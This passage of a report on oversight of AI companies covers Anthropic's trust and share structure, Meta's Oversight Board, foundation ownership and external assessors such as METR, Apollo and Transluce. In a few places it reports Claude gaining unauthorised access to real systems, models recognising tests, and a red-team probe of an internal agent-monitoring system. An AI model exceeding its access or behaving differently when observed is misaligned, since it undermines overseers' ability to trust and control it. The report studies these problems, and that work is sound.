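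Lichtenberg also reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. The seven founders therefore own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, but they control just over half of the general vote. Selling or giving away shares does not reduce that control, so they would keep it even after giving away 80% of their stakes, as each has pledged to do.

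The founders can now fill three of the board's seven seats and the trust four, but the trust does not have full control over all of its seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, explains that one of the four is for a "designated" director. If the trust names this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of the employees.

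The designated director can hold the deciding vote. The trust freely controls three of the seven seats and the founders control three, while the choice of the seventh director can depend on a committee and the staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That is right for the designated seat, but they cannot choose the trust's other three directors.

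Management also has a place on the nominating committee. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board, and such companies do not need a fully independent nominating committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, says that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's control therefore allows a senior executive to help contest the trust's choice of a director.

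Anthropic's staff thus have a formal say that OpenAI's lacked in 2023, though on a much narrower question. This might make a conflict more orderly, and employees who worry about safety could side with the trustees. But many employees own stock, and trustees who expect to lose the vote may choose a director whom management likes.

### Who can amend or end the trust

Anthropic's original design included a fail-safe that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the trust gained power. An automated fact-check on Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a weak source, puts the requirement at 85% of the voting power from about November 2025. That figure describes a private company whose outside investors' votes still mattered.

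By autumn 2026 the charter itself contained no such override. In the version Anthropic adopted in September, loops found only a way to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock, which required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes of stock. He presumed the trust agreement still contained some way to dissolve the trust.

The listing then changed who could form a majority. If an 85% rule applied to the general vote today, the founders' special share would supply 50.1 points, and the other 34.9 would have to come from Class A, which has 49.9. The founders would therefore need about 70% of the Class A votes, and the public investors could not reach 85% without the founders even if all of them agreed. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that changing the structure in practice requires substantial agreement among several parties.

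The filing also addresses what would happen if Class T disappeared or passed to someone who does not share Anthropic's mission. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. The public cannot enforce those provisions, so they protect the mission much less than a trustee who can dismiss a director does.

### What the trust cannot decide

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the registration statement denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, they cannot halt a model's release. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker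 that he had seen no explicit rule leaving the decision on a dangerous release to the board.

A Wall Street Journal report, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the trust could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. The report appeared four days before the filing and need not contradict it, since a body can have a veto over rare events, such as changes to its own share, but not over products. Before the listing, according to loops, Anthropic also had to warn the trust in advance if it planned to hand a sufficiently capable model to someone else or if a majority of its shares was about to change hands. A warning gives the trustees time to act through their directors.

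If the trustees believe a model is too dangerous to release and the chief executive disagrees, they can advise him to wait and ask the directors they appointed to argue for a delay. If those directors side with management, the trustees can only replace them and hope the new directors overrule the chief executive before the release. The trust has few powers between giving advice and changing the board, whereas OpenAI's committee has delayed models by requesting information.

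### The case for the trust and the charge against it

John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, the lawyers who helped design the trust, present it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) as an attempt "to fine-tune the levers of corporate governance". They start from the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful. In a public benefit corporation, stockholders normally choose the directors and can replace any who put the public first. Anthropic wanted to give directors "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance profit against the public interest, so it arranged for people without shares to elect most of them.

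The law gives only stockholders power over directors. The trust is a good answer to this weakness because it extends that power to people who gain nothing from a higher share price. It may also help directors be cautious when they would otherwise expect investors to vote them out.

Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic's investors, of which Google and Amazon were among the largest, could perhaps vote to abolish the trust or change its terms. Anthropic had not disclosed how large a vote this would take. A trustee who expected such a vote would hesitate to annoy the investors, so they might never need to hold one.

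The listing has mostly removed this danger, since Amazon and Google now hold mainly non-voting Class N shares. But these companies have other leverage. Zinner reports that Google had agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion in further financing on certain conditions, and that about $10 billion remained available after Google bought stock at the listing. Broadcom bought about $1 billion of shares and also supplies Anthropic's computing equipment. If such suppliers objected to a long delay, they could make it harder for Anthropic to pay for its computers, regardless of their voting power.

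The founders are now the people most able to resist the trust. They have said they take the dangers of AI seriously, and they may be more willing to give up profit than ordinary investors. In that case the structure protects the mission well, but mainly because of the founders' own convictions.

The trustees' independence has limits too. They have no shares in Anthropic, but nothing has prevented the company from hiring a trustee. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. No evidence shows that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. Still, a senior post at a company worth more than a trillion dollars is a large reward, and a trustee who hopes for one has reason to stay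 on good terms with the company's executives. Barring trustees from such jobs for several years after they leave the trust would be an easy remedy.

The trustees' expertise is another weakness. Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first trustees but left the trust in 2024. In October 2026 the four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston worried that the trust lacked expertise in the loss of control over AI. Mowshowitz writes that it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

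### Has the trust changed a decision?

The trust's appointments are the only public evidence of its influence. It has appointed Kreps, Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and, almost certainly, Liddell to the board. All four are experienced business executives, and ordinary investors might well have elected them too. The appointments show that the trust uses its power, but not that Anthropic's board would be different without it.

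No public record shows the trustees making Anthropic delay a model, drop a contract or spend more on safety than it had planned. No trustee is known to have objected publicly when the company weakened its pledge to pause development. The trustees may have changed plans in private, and executives may have avoided proposals they expected the trustees to dislike. For OpenAI's committee, there is at least sworn testimony about two requests for delay. Anthropic could provide more evidence of the trustees' influence by publishing each year which matters it consulted them on, what they advised and whether it agreed.

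### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, announced its Oversight Board after years of criticism over what it removed from its platforms and what it left up. The board began hearing cases in 2020. Its members are mostly lawyers, academics, journalists and former politicians. They have no power over Meta's directors or its AI models.

Under its charter, the board can rule on individual posts and recommend policy changes. Meta must follow a ruling to restore or remove a post unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to reply publicly to a recommendation, normally within 60 days. Meta almost always obeys the rulings, but it loses very little by following each one. In the inequality for penalties, its gain from disobeying is therefore close to zero, so even mild embarrassment is enough to make it comply.

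In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also urged Meta to suspend his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts. The board could only advise on the suspension, which would have angered a government in a country where Meta had many users.

The board had more effect in the case of Donald Trump's account. Facebook had suspended it indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and asked the board to review the decision. The board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook could not impose an indefinite penalty, and gave it six months to choose another. Facebook chose a two-year suspension and published rules for similar cases. This is fair evidence that the board constrained the company, because Facebook had tried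 to pass a difficult decision to the board and had to make it itself.

By the board's own count, Meta has carried out or made progress on about three quarters of its more than 300 recommendations. The figure is hard to interpret because it includes partial steps and work still under way, and the board sometimes has to rely on Meta's own account of what it has done. It also counts a clearer notice to users the same as a change that would reduce revenue. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hate speech and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. The board later criticised the haste of these changes but could not reverse them.

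Meta also controls much of what the board knows. In the Trump case, Facebook declined to answer several of the board's questions. Later in 2021, the board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users more lenient treatment. By then, the Wall Street Journal had reported the programme's size, based on leaked documents.

The funding is better protected. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. The trust pays the board's members and staff, and Meta cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. But the money will eventually run out, and Meta decides whether to provide more. The board can therefore safely displease Meta with a ruling on one post, but doing so repeatedly over years is riskier for its future funding.

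### Companies owned by foundations

Large companies have operated under nonprofit control for generations, especially in Denmark, where foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and his co-authors found in 2018 that foundation-controlled companies survive longer, borrow less and replace their managers less often than other companies do. Foundation control is therefore compatible with commercial success, and it seems to make managers more patient.

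The research is weaker evidence about restraint, because it measures profits, debt and survival, not whether a foundation stopped its company from doing something lucrative and harmful. Founders may also be more likely to leave sound companies to foundations, which would explain part of the difference. Danish foundations operate under a special law and a public supervisor, while Anthropic's trust has no equivalent of either.

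Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann examined 113 foundation-owned Danish companies and measured "managerial distance", meaning how separate the foundation's board was from the company it owned. Companies did better financially when the distance was greater. The finding is a correlation, but it counts against OpenAI's overlapping boards and in favour of Anthropic's separate trustees.

A foundation with secure voting control can also replace a board and make the change last. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls about three quarters of the votes in Novo Nordisk, disagreed with the company's board over how many directors to replace. The chairman and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chairman took over. Unlike OpenAI's researchers in 2023, Novo Nordisk's did not threaten to leave. But the foundation wanted the company to compete harder, and staff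 and investors have less reason to resist that than an owner's attempt to slow the company down.

### Ben & Jerry's

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's is a closer parallel for a mission board that works against its company's financial interest. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, the sale agreement created an independent board to protect the brand's social mission, while Unilever kept control of finance and operations. The board's members chose their own successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do.

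In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories occupied by Israel. Seven American states responded by selling pension holdings worth almost $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told the magazine that the board's members were hard to remove and "could do whatever they wanted", however much damage they caused Unilever. He called the arrangement "ill-considered".

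Fried's criticism applies to any overseers who bear none of the costs of their decisions, including Anthropic's trustees. But he seems to overstate the power of Ben & Jerry's board, because Unilever got around it in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling the ice cream in the territories. The board sued, a federal judge declined to block the transfer, and the two sides settled. The board kept all its formal powers, but they no longer covered the Israeli business.

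After the settlement, the board sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements on Gaza. Unilever then moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which introduced a nine-year limit on board service in December 2025. The limit made the independent board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, ineligible. Because term limits are an ordinary part of good governance, a company can easily use one to remove an overseer it finds inconvenient.

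Anthropic could try something similar by moving its most capable model, or the computers that run it, into another company whose board the trust does not elect. The duty to warn the trust before transferring such a model seems meant for this case. But a warning would help only if the trustees could replace enough directors before the deal closed, and one replacement might have to wait for an employee vote.

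## Independent assessors with access inside the company

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's trustees learn about their companies mostly from the companies' own managers. An independent assessor is an outside organisation that examines a company's models or safety practices. The company gives it access to material that outsiders normally can't see, so it can tell directors and the public what managers have missed or kept quiet. Groups that grade companies on public information don't have this access, and neither do researchers who probe released products without permission.

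Assessors usually cannot stop or punish anything themselves, but they raise p, the chance of exposure in the inequality for penalties.

### Testing models, reviewing reports and auditing practices

In the simplest kind of assessment, outsiders give a model tasks and record what it does. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the work on GPT-5 included tests for deception and offensive cyberattacks. A test can prove that a model is capable of something dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will behave well later, partly because models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Apollo says in *Scheming research* that it had less confidence in its results because the model was aware of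 the tests.

Tests of a finished model also come too late for anything that goes wrong during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to do the deeper assessments it recommended, but the timing supports its argument, since the models involved were still unreleased.

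A second approach is to review the company's own case for safety. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its current models pose little danger, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, checks the reasoning. In May 2026, METR reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research (METR, 2026). It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in an internal survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too coarse to prove much. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests. A careful reviewer can catch weak arguments this way, but will find it much harder to catch facts that the company left out.

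Auditing a company's practices means checking how it actually works, such as whether its monitors cover all the AI agents it uses internally and who is told about a warning. Such an audit might have revealed in June 2026 that OpenAI's teams had not told each other about their agents' behaviour. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes an early attempt. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. This was a useful result for so little work, but one person could examine only a small part of the company.

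Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a broader METR assessment that spring. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies would start operating outside their developers' control.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks words such as "auditing" and "verifying" imply too much. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies rarely make claims about risk precise enough to verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Her objection is convincing for the question of escape, but less so for simpler questions, such as whether a particular monitor was running on a particular day or whether the board received a warning.

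### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for such audits. Auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. The plan covers the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally.

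The proposal grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL). The level measures how far readers can rely on the audit's findings, not how safe the company is, so a high-level audit could show with great confidence that a company is dangerous.

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. Auditors spend a limited time on a particular system and depend heavily on information from the company.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public material and less reliance on the company's word. Auditors also examine risks across the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
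- **AAL-3** goes further in the same direction, with auditors taking fewer of the company's statements for granted and checking the full range of its systems and procedures.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company was deceiving them about anything important.

Neither of the two highest levels is feasible yet. Auditors need more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This access can include the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of decisions, and interviews with staff. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

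An honest mistake at Anthropic shows why it matters who selects the evidence. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while staff were assembling records to share with METR, they found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. An assessor given only the original set could not have known about the fourth case. But Anthropic found that case because it was preparing for an outside review, before METR had read anything. This is fairly good evidence that assessors affect how carefully a company checks its own work, although Anthropic might have found the missing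 records eventually.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes strict rules on conflicts of interest. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between an auditor and a company would have to wait out a "cooling-off period". The paper also calls for new ways of paying auditors so that they depend less on the companies they examine. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would be able to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

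Staff from METR, Apollo Research and the research lab Transluce helped write the proposal, and all three organisations would gain work if companies adopted it. But they would also have to follow its rules, some of which would be costly for them. A larger problem is that auditors still could not stop a release. They would send their full reports to executives and directors, and sometimes to regulators, who would have to decide what to do.

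### METR's reviews of Anthropic

On October 20, METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). The report bases its case on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from some other kinds of misalignment.

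In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. They believed this mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, a reason that becomes weaker as models become more capable. They gave much less credit to the company's training methods and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

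The reviewers read some examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, and concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report therefore know that worse evidence exists but cannot judge how bad it is.

The terms of the review also let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments, none of which altered a conclusion. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting such a critical review be published. But even an unused veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because outsiders wouldn't know about a review that a company had suppressed.

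METR had started this work before Anthropic announced broader access for evaluators, and its next review had better terms. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing material mattered. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI systems automating AI research.

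This second disagreement may be the more important one. Anthropic wrote the threshold and normally decides whether its models have crossed it, but here an outsider with access to the evidence publicly disagreed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's accompanying study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work alarmed people in the field, some of whom called for regulation.

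Neither review is known to have made Anthropic delay a model or restrict its use inside the company. METR has had a clearer effect on what Anthropic writes. For its March review, METR (2026) read two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and it expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the later one. The May review also led to a revised version. Correcting a report requires little of a company, so these revisions are weak evidence of constraint. But they make it harder for Anthropic to defend a later decision with an argument that METR has already shown to be flawed.

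### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to its systems, documents and staff. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive committed to hosting such evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access" too. On November 16, OpenAI announced four pilots in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

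| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, should follow |
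| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Transluce's assessors will have real but narrow access inside OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that they will be able to read models' raw reasoning and examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and also approves the people Transluce sends. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's, and it will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

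The limits on conversation may matter more than the limits on documents. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer worried about a manager's decision is unlikely to raise it on those terms. In the Hugging Face case, the important questions were which team knew what and whom it had told, and an outsider would look for the answers in such conversations and messages.

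OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These are reasonable points about a pilot, but they do not explain why Altman promised so much more in September.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the issue with its contact at the company. It can then go to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and if that is not enough, it can approach the committee directly. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This may be the most valuable part of the arrangement, because during the pilot the committee will have some technical information that did not come through management.

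OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can request the removal of trade secrets and other non-public information. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), do not allow OpenAI to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce and Apollo may both explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency", and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats it as essential to the deal. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

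Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less so for evidence that managers ignored a warning.

The most serious restriction is that Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that such a model behaved like the one behind most of the damage at Hugging Face, it could tell the committee but not the public.

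**Conflicts of interest.** OpenAI's protocols for the pilots provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, and OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A firm that helps researchers improve their models is closer to a supplier than an auditor, though Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer.

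These terms fall short of what evaluators have asked for. In September more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for access equal to that of senior employees doing comparable work and for private conversations with relevant staff. It also calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the company and for their funding to continue even if their report is unflattering.

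Because the pilots are short, OpenAI can let an assessor's term run out if the assessor displeases it, without having to expel them. Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details, and Transluce's published terms do not oblige OpenAI to go ahead. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Assessors would then have time to see whether a company fixed the problems they found, and removing them would be much more conspicuous.

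### The auditors promised to the White House

The six companies that signed the White House accord have until December 31, 2026, to engage outside auditors. OpenAI has presented its embedded assessments as part of meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz considers that plausible. If the assessments do count, the accord's standard for an auditor is fairly loose, since a six-week study of a company's own tests could count towards it.

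Another problem is that the companies will choose their auditors before the auditors have a common standard to apply, because the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January. An auditor could then do little more than confirm that a company followed its own procedures, even if they were lax. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her question is fair, although her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements.

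### When the company chooses its own auditor

The main objection to all these arrangements is that the company picks the assessor and controls the access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff for the job. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for accountants. Aswad (2026), a law professor who has overseen a company at its invitation as a member of Meta's Oversight Board, also questions in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach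 will create meaningful oversight.

METR's reviews count against the crudest version of the objection, because an organisation that Anthropic had captured would probably not have called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate". Subtler influence is harder to rule out, since nobody outside would notice if METR left out an awkward question. Assessors' funding raises similar problems.

In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in an industry where they could check auditors' reports against actual emissions. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The economists studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 to a different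 system for two years and left the rest under the old rules.

The new system changed several things at once. Factories no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of sites, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limit. For particulates (dust and soot in the air), they reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit, when the true figure was 59%, so they reported at most about one in eight violations. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction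 came from the worst polluters.

This is unusually strong evidence, because chance decided which factories faced the new rules. It supports the objection's central point, that companies got the results they wanted from auditors they chose and paid. It also shows that honest audits can change a company's conduct. But the experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at the same time, so we can't tell from it how much assigning auditors at random would help by itself.

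The comparison with AI is also weaker on penalties. Gujarat's regulator could fine or close a factory, and the worst polluters had the most to lose from an accurate report. Honest auditing raised p where q and L were already substantial. An AI company that receives a bad report from METR faces embarrassment and possibly difficult questions from its directors.

Pollution from a chimney is also much easier to measure than misalignment in a model. A second engineer can repeat a pollution reading, but two competent, honest assessors may disagree about whether a model is misaligned. Repeat checks would work better on a company's practices. For example, a second team could simulate misbehaviour by an internal agent and see whether the company's monitors and its first assessor detected it.

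Random assignment would also be less effective in AI because there are perhaps half a dozen leading developers and not many more organisations able to assess them. An auditor in Gujarat who offended one factory could expect work from many others, but an AI assessor who made enemies at two companies would lose much of its access to the industry. The small number of participants would, however, make a common fund easier to set up, and a neutral body could keep a list of assessors who had already passed security checks. Such a list would address OpenAI's legitimate concern about whom it lets into its offices without letting the company choose who examines it.

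By the standards of the Gujarat experiment, OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce solves part of the payment problem, because Transluce takes no fee. But OpenAI still chose Transluce, and the published terms don't provide for a second team to repeat its work. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for the whole state in 2015. American law does not require random assignment for AI auditors. Illinois's SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues cite, requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year but leaves the hiring to them.

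## Public grades and the tracking of company promises

Assessors such as METR can examine only what a company agrees to show them, but anyone can grade a company on what it has already made public. A public grade is a score, letter or rank that outsiders give a company based on its published policies and test results, news reports, and any answers it sends to their questions. Graders cannot delay a model or fine its developer, so they can pressure a company only through its reputation.

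Public grades can influence a company's decisions indirectly, through its reputation. A company's descriptions of its safety practices run to hundreds of pages, and few customers or legislators will read them. Graders condense them into grades that people can compare, and journalists report which company came last. Customers or job applicants may then think worse of that company, and executives who expect this may change something before the next grades are published. A poor ranking can also have a more direct effect by helping an employee who has long wanted the company to publish more persuade colleagues.

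In the inequality for penalties, graders add little to p, the chance of exposure, because they don't uncover what the company has kept secret. They mainly raise q, the chance that somebody reacts, by making scattered facts easy to compare. The size of the loss depends on the people who read the grades.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since October 2023, researchers at Stanford and several other universities have graded AI companies on how open they are about their foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of this index. The index measures what companies disclose, not how safely they behave, so a company that described a bad practice in enough detail would earn a point for disclosing it.

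The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In 2025, they covered the resources that go into a model, such as training data, human labour and computing power (34 indicators), the model itself, including its capabilities and risks (30), and what happens after release (36). For example, one indicator covers how much computing power the final training run used, and another covers whether the company has published a policy protecting whistleblowers.

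The researchers ask each company to write a report answering all the indicators. If an important company declines, they compile a report from public sources. Two researchers score every indicator separately and then settle their disagreements. The company sees the draft and can correct it or disclose more. In 2025 this last step raised scores by almost ten points on average, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering.

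| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that wrote their own report | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 0 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 7 | 40.7 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers used only public information, but in 2024 they asked companies to write reports and let them include new information. The companies disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators on average. This is good evidence that the index changed what companies did, because they published the information in reports the researchers had requested.

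Many of the new disclosures were minor concessions. Several companies said they did not use human labour to create training data, and others clarified how they enforce their rules for users. A few made a more substantial concession by revealing for the first time how much computing power and what hardware they had used, which competitors can learn from.

### Which of the later declines are real

The average score fell from 58 to about 40 in 2025, but the two averages are not comparable because the researchers had rewritten most of the index. Nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 were adapted from old ones, some of them made stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in very general terms, such as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

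The set of companies scored had changed too. Four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22 points. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell only from about 55 to 49. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and the business software company Writer from 56 to 72. The other seven fell, including Meta, from 60 to 31, and the French company Mistral, from 55 to 18.

The share of companies that wrote their own reports also fell, from 14 of the 19 that the researchers contacted in 2024 to 7 of 23 in 2025. Those that did scored about twice as high as the rest, partly because they could include facts that no outsider would have found. Refusing to take part makes a company less open, but it doesn't mean that the company withdrew anything it had already published.

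The nine unchanged indicators give the clearest evidence that companies stopped disclosing information they had once shared. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named nobody in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had put the size of its training data at 1.2 trillion tokens (pieces of words) but gave no figure for its newer model. Meta had reported both the type and number of chips it trained on, but later reported only the type and the total hours of use. Mistral instead lost a point because of a change in what it sells. It had let anyone download its earlier flagship model but did not offer the new one for download.

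These declines are real, but they concern new models. The companies left the facts about older models public but stopped supplying the same facts about their successors, which matter more to the public because they are more capable.

The reasons appear to be mostly commercial and legal. Wan and colleagues note that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies may regard their computing power as a competitive advantage. Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. The five largest American developers in the index all scored in the middle, and the researchers suspect that such companies want to avoid the bottom but gain little from reaching the top. Their guess fits how reputation usually works, since newspapers report who came last and hardly anyone chooses a chatbot based on small differences in its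 maker's rank.

IBM's score of 95 doesn't contradict this. IBM sells models to other businesses, which want to know what they are buying, and advertises its models as trustworthy. It probably gains customers by being open, so its score is weak evidence that the index made it give anything up.

### The AI Safety Index

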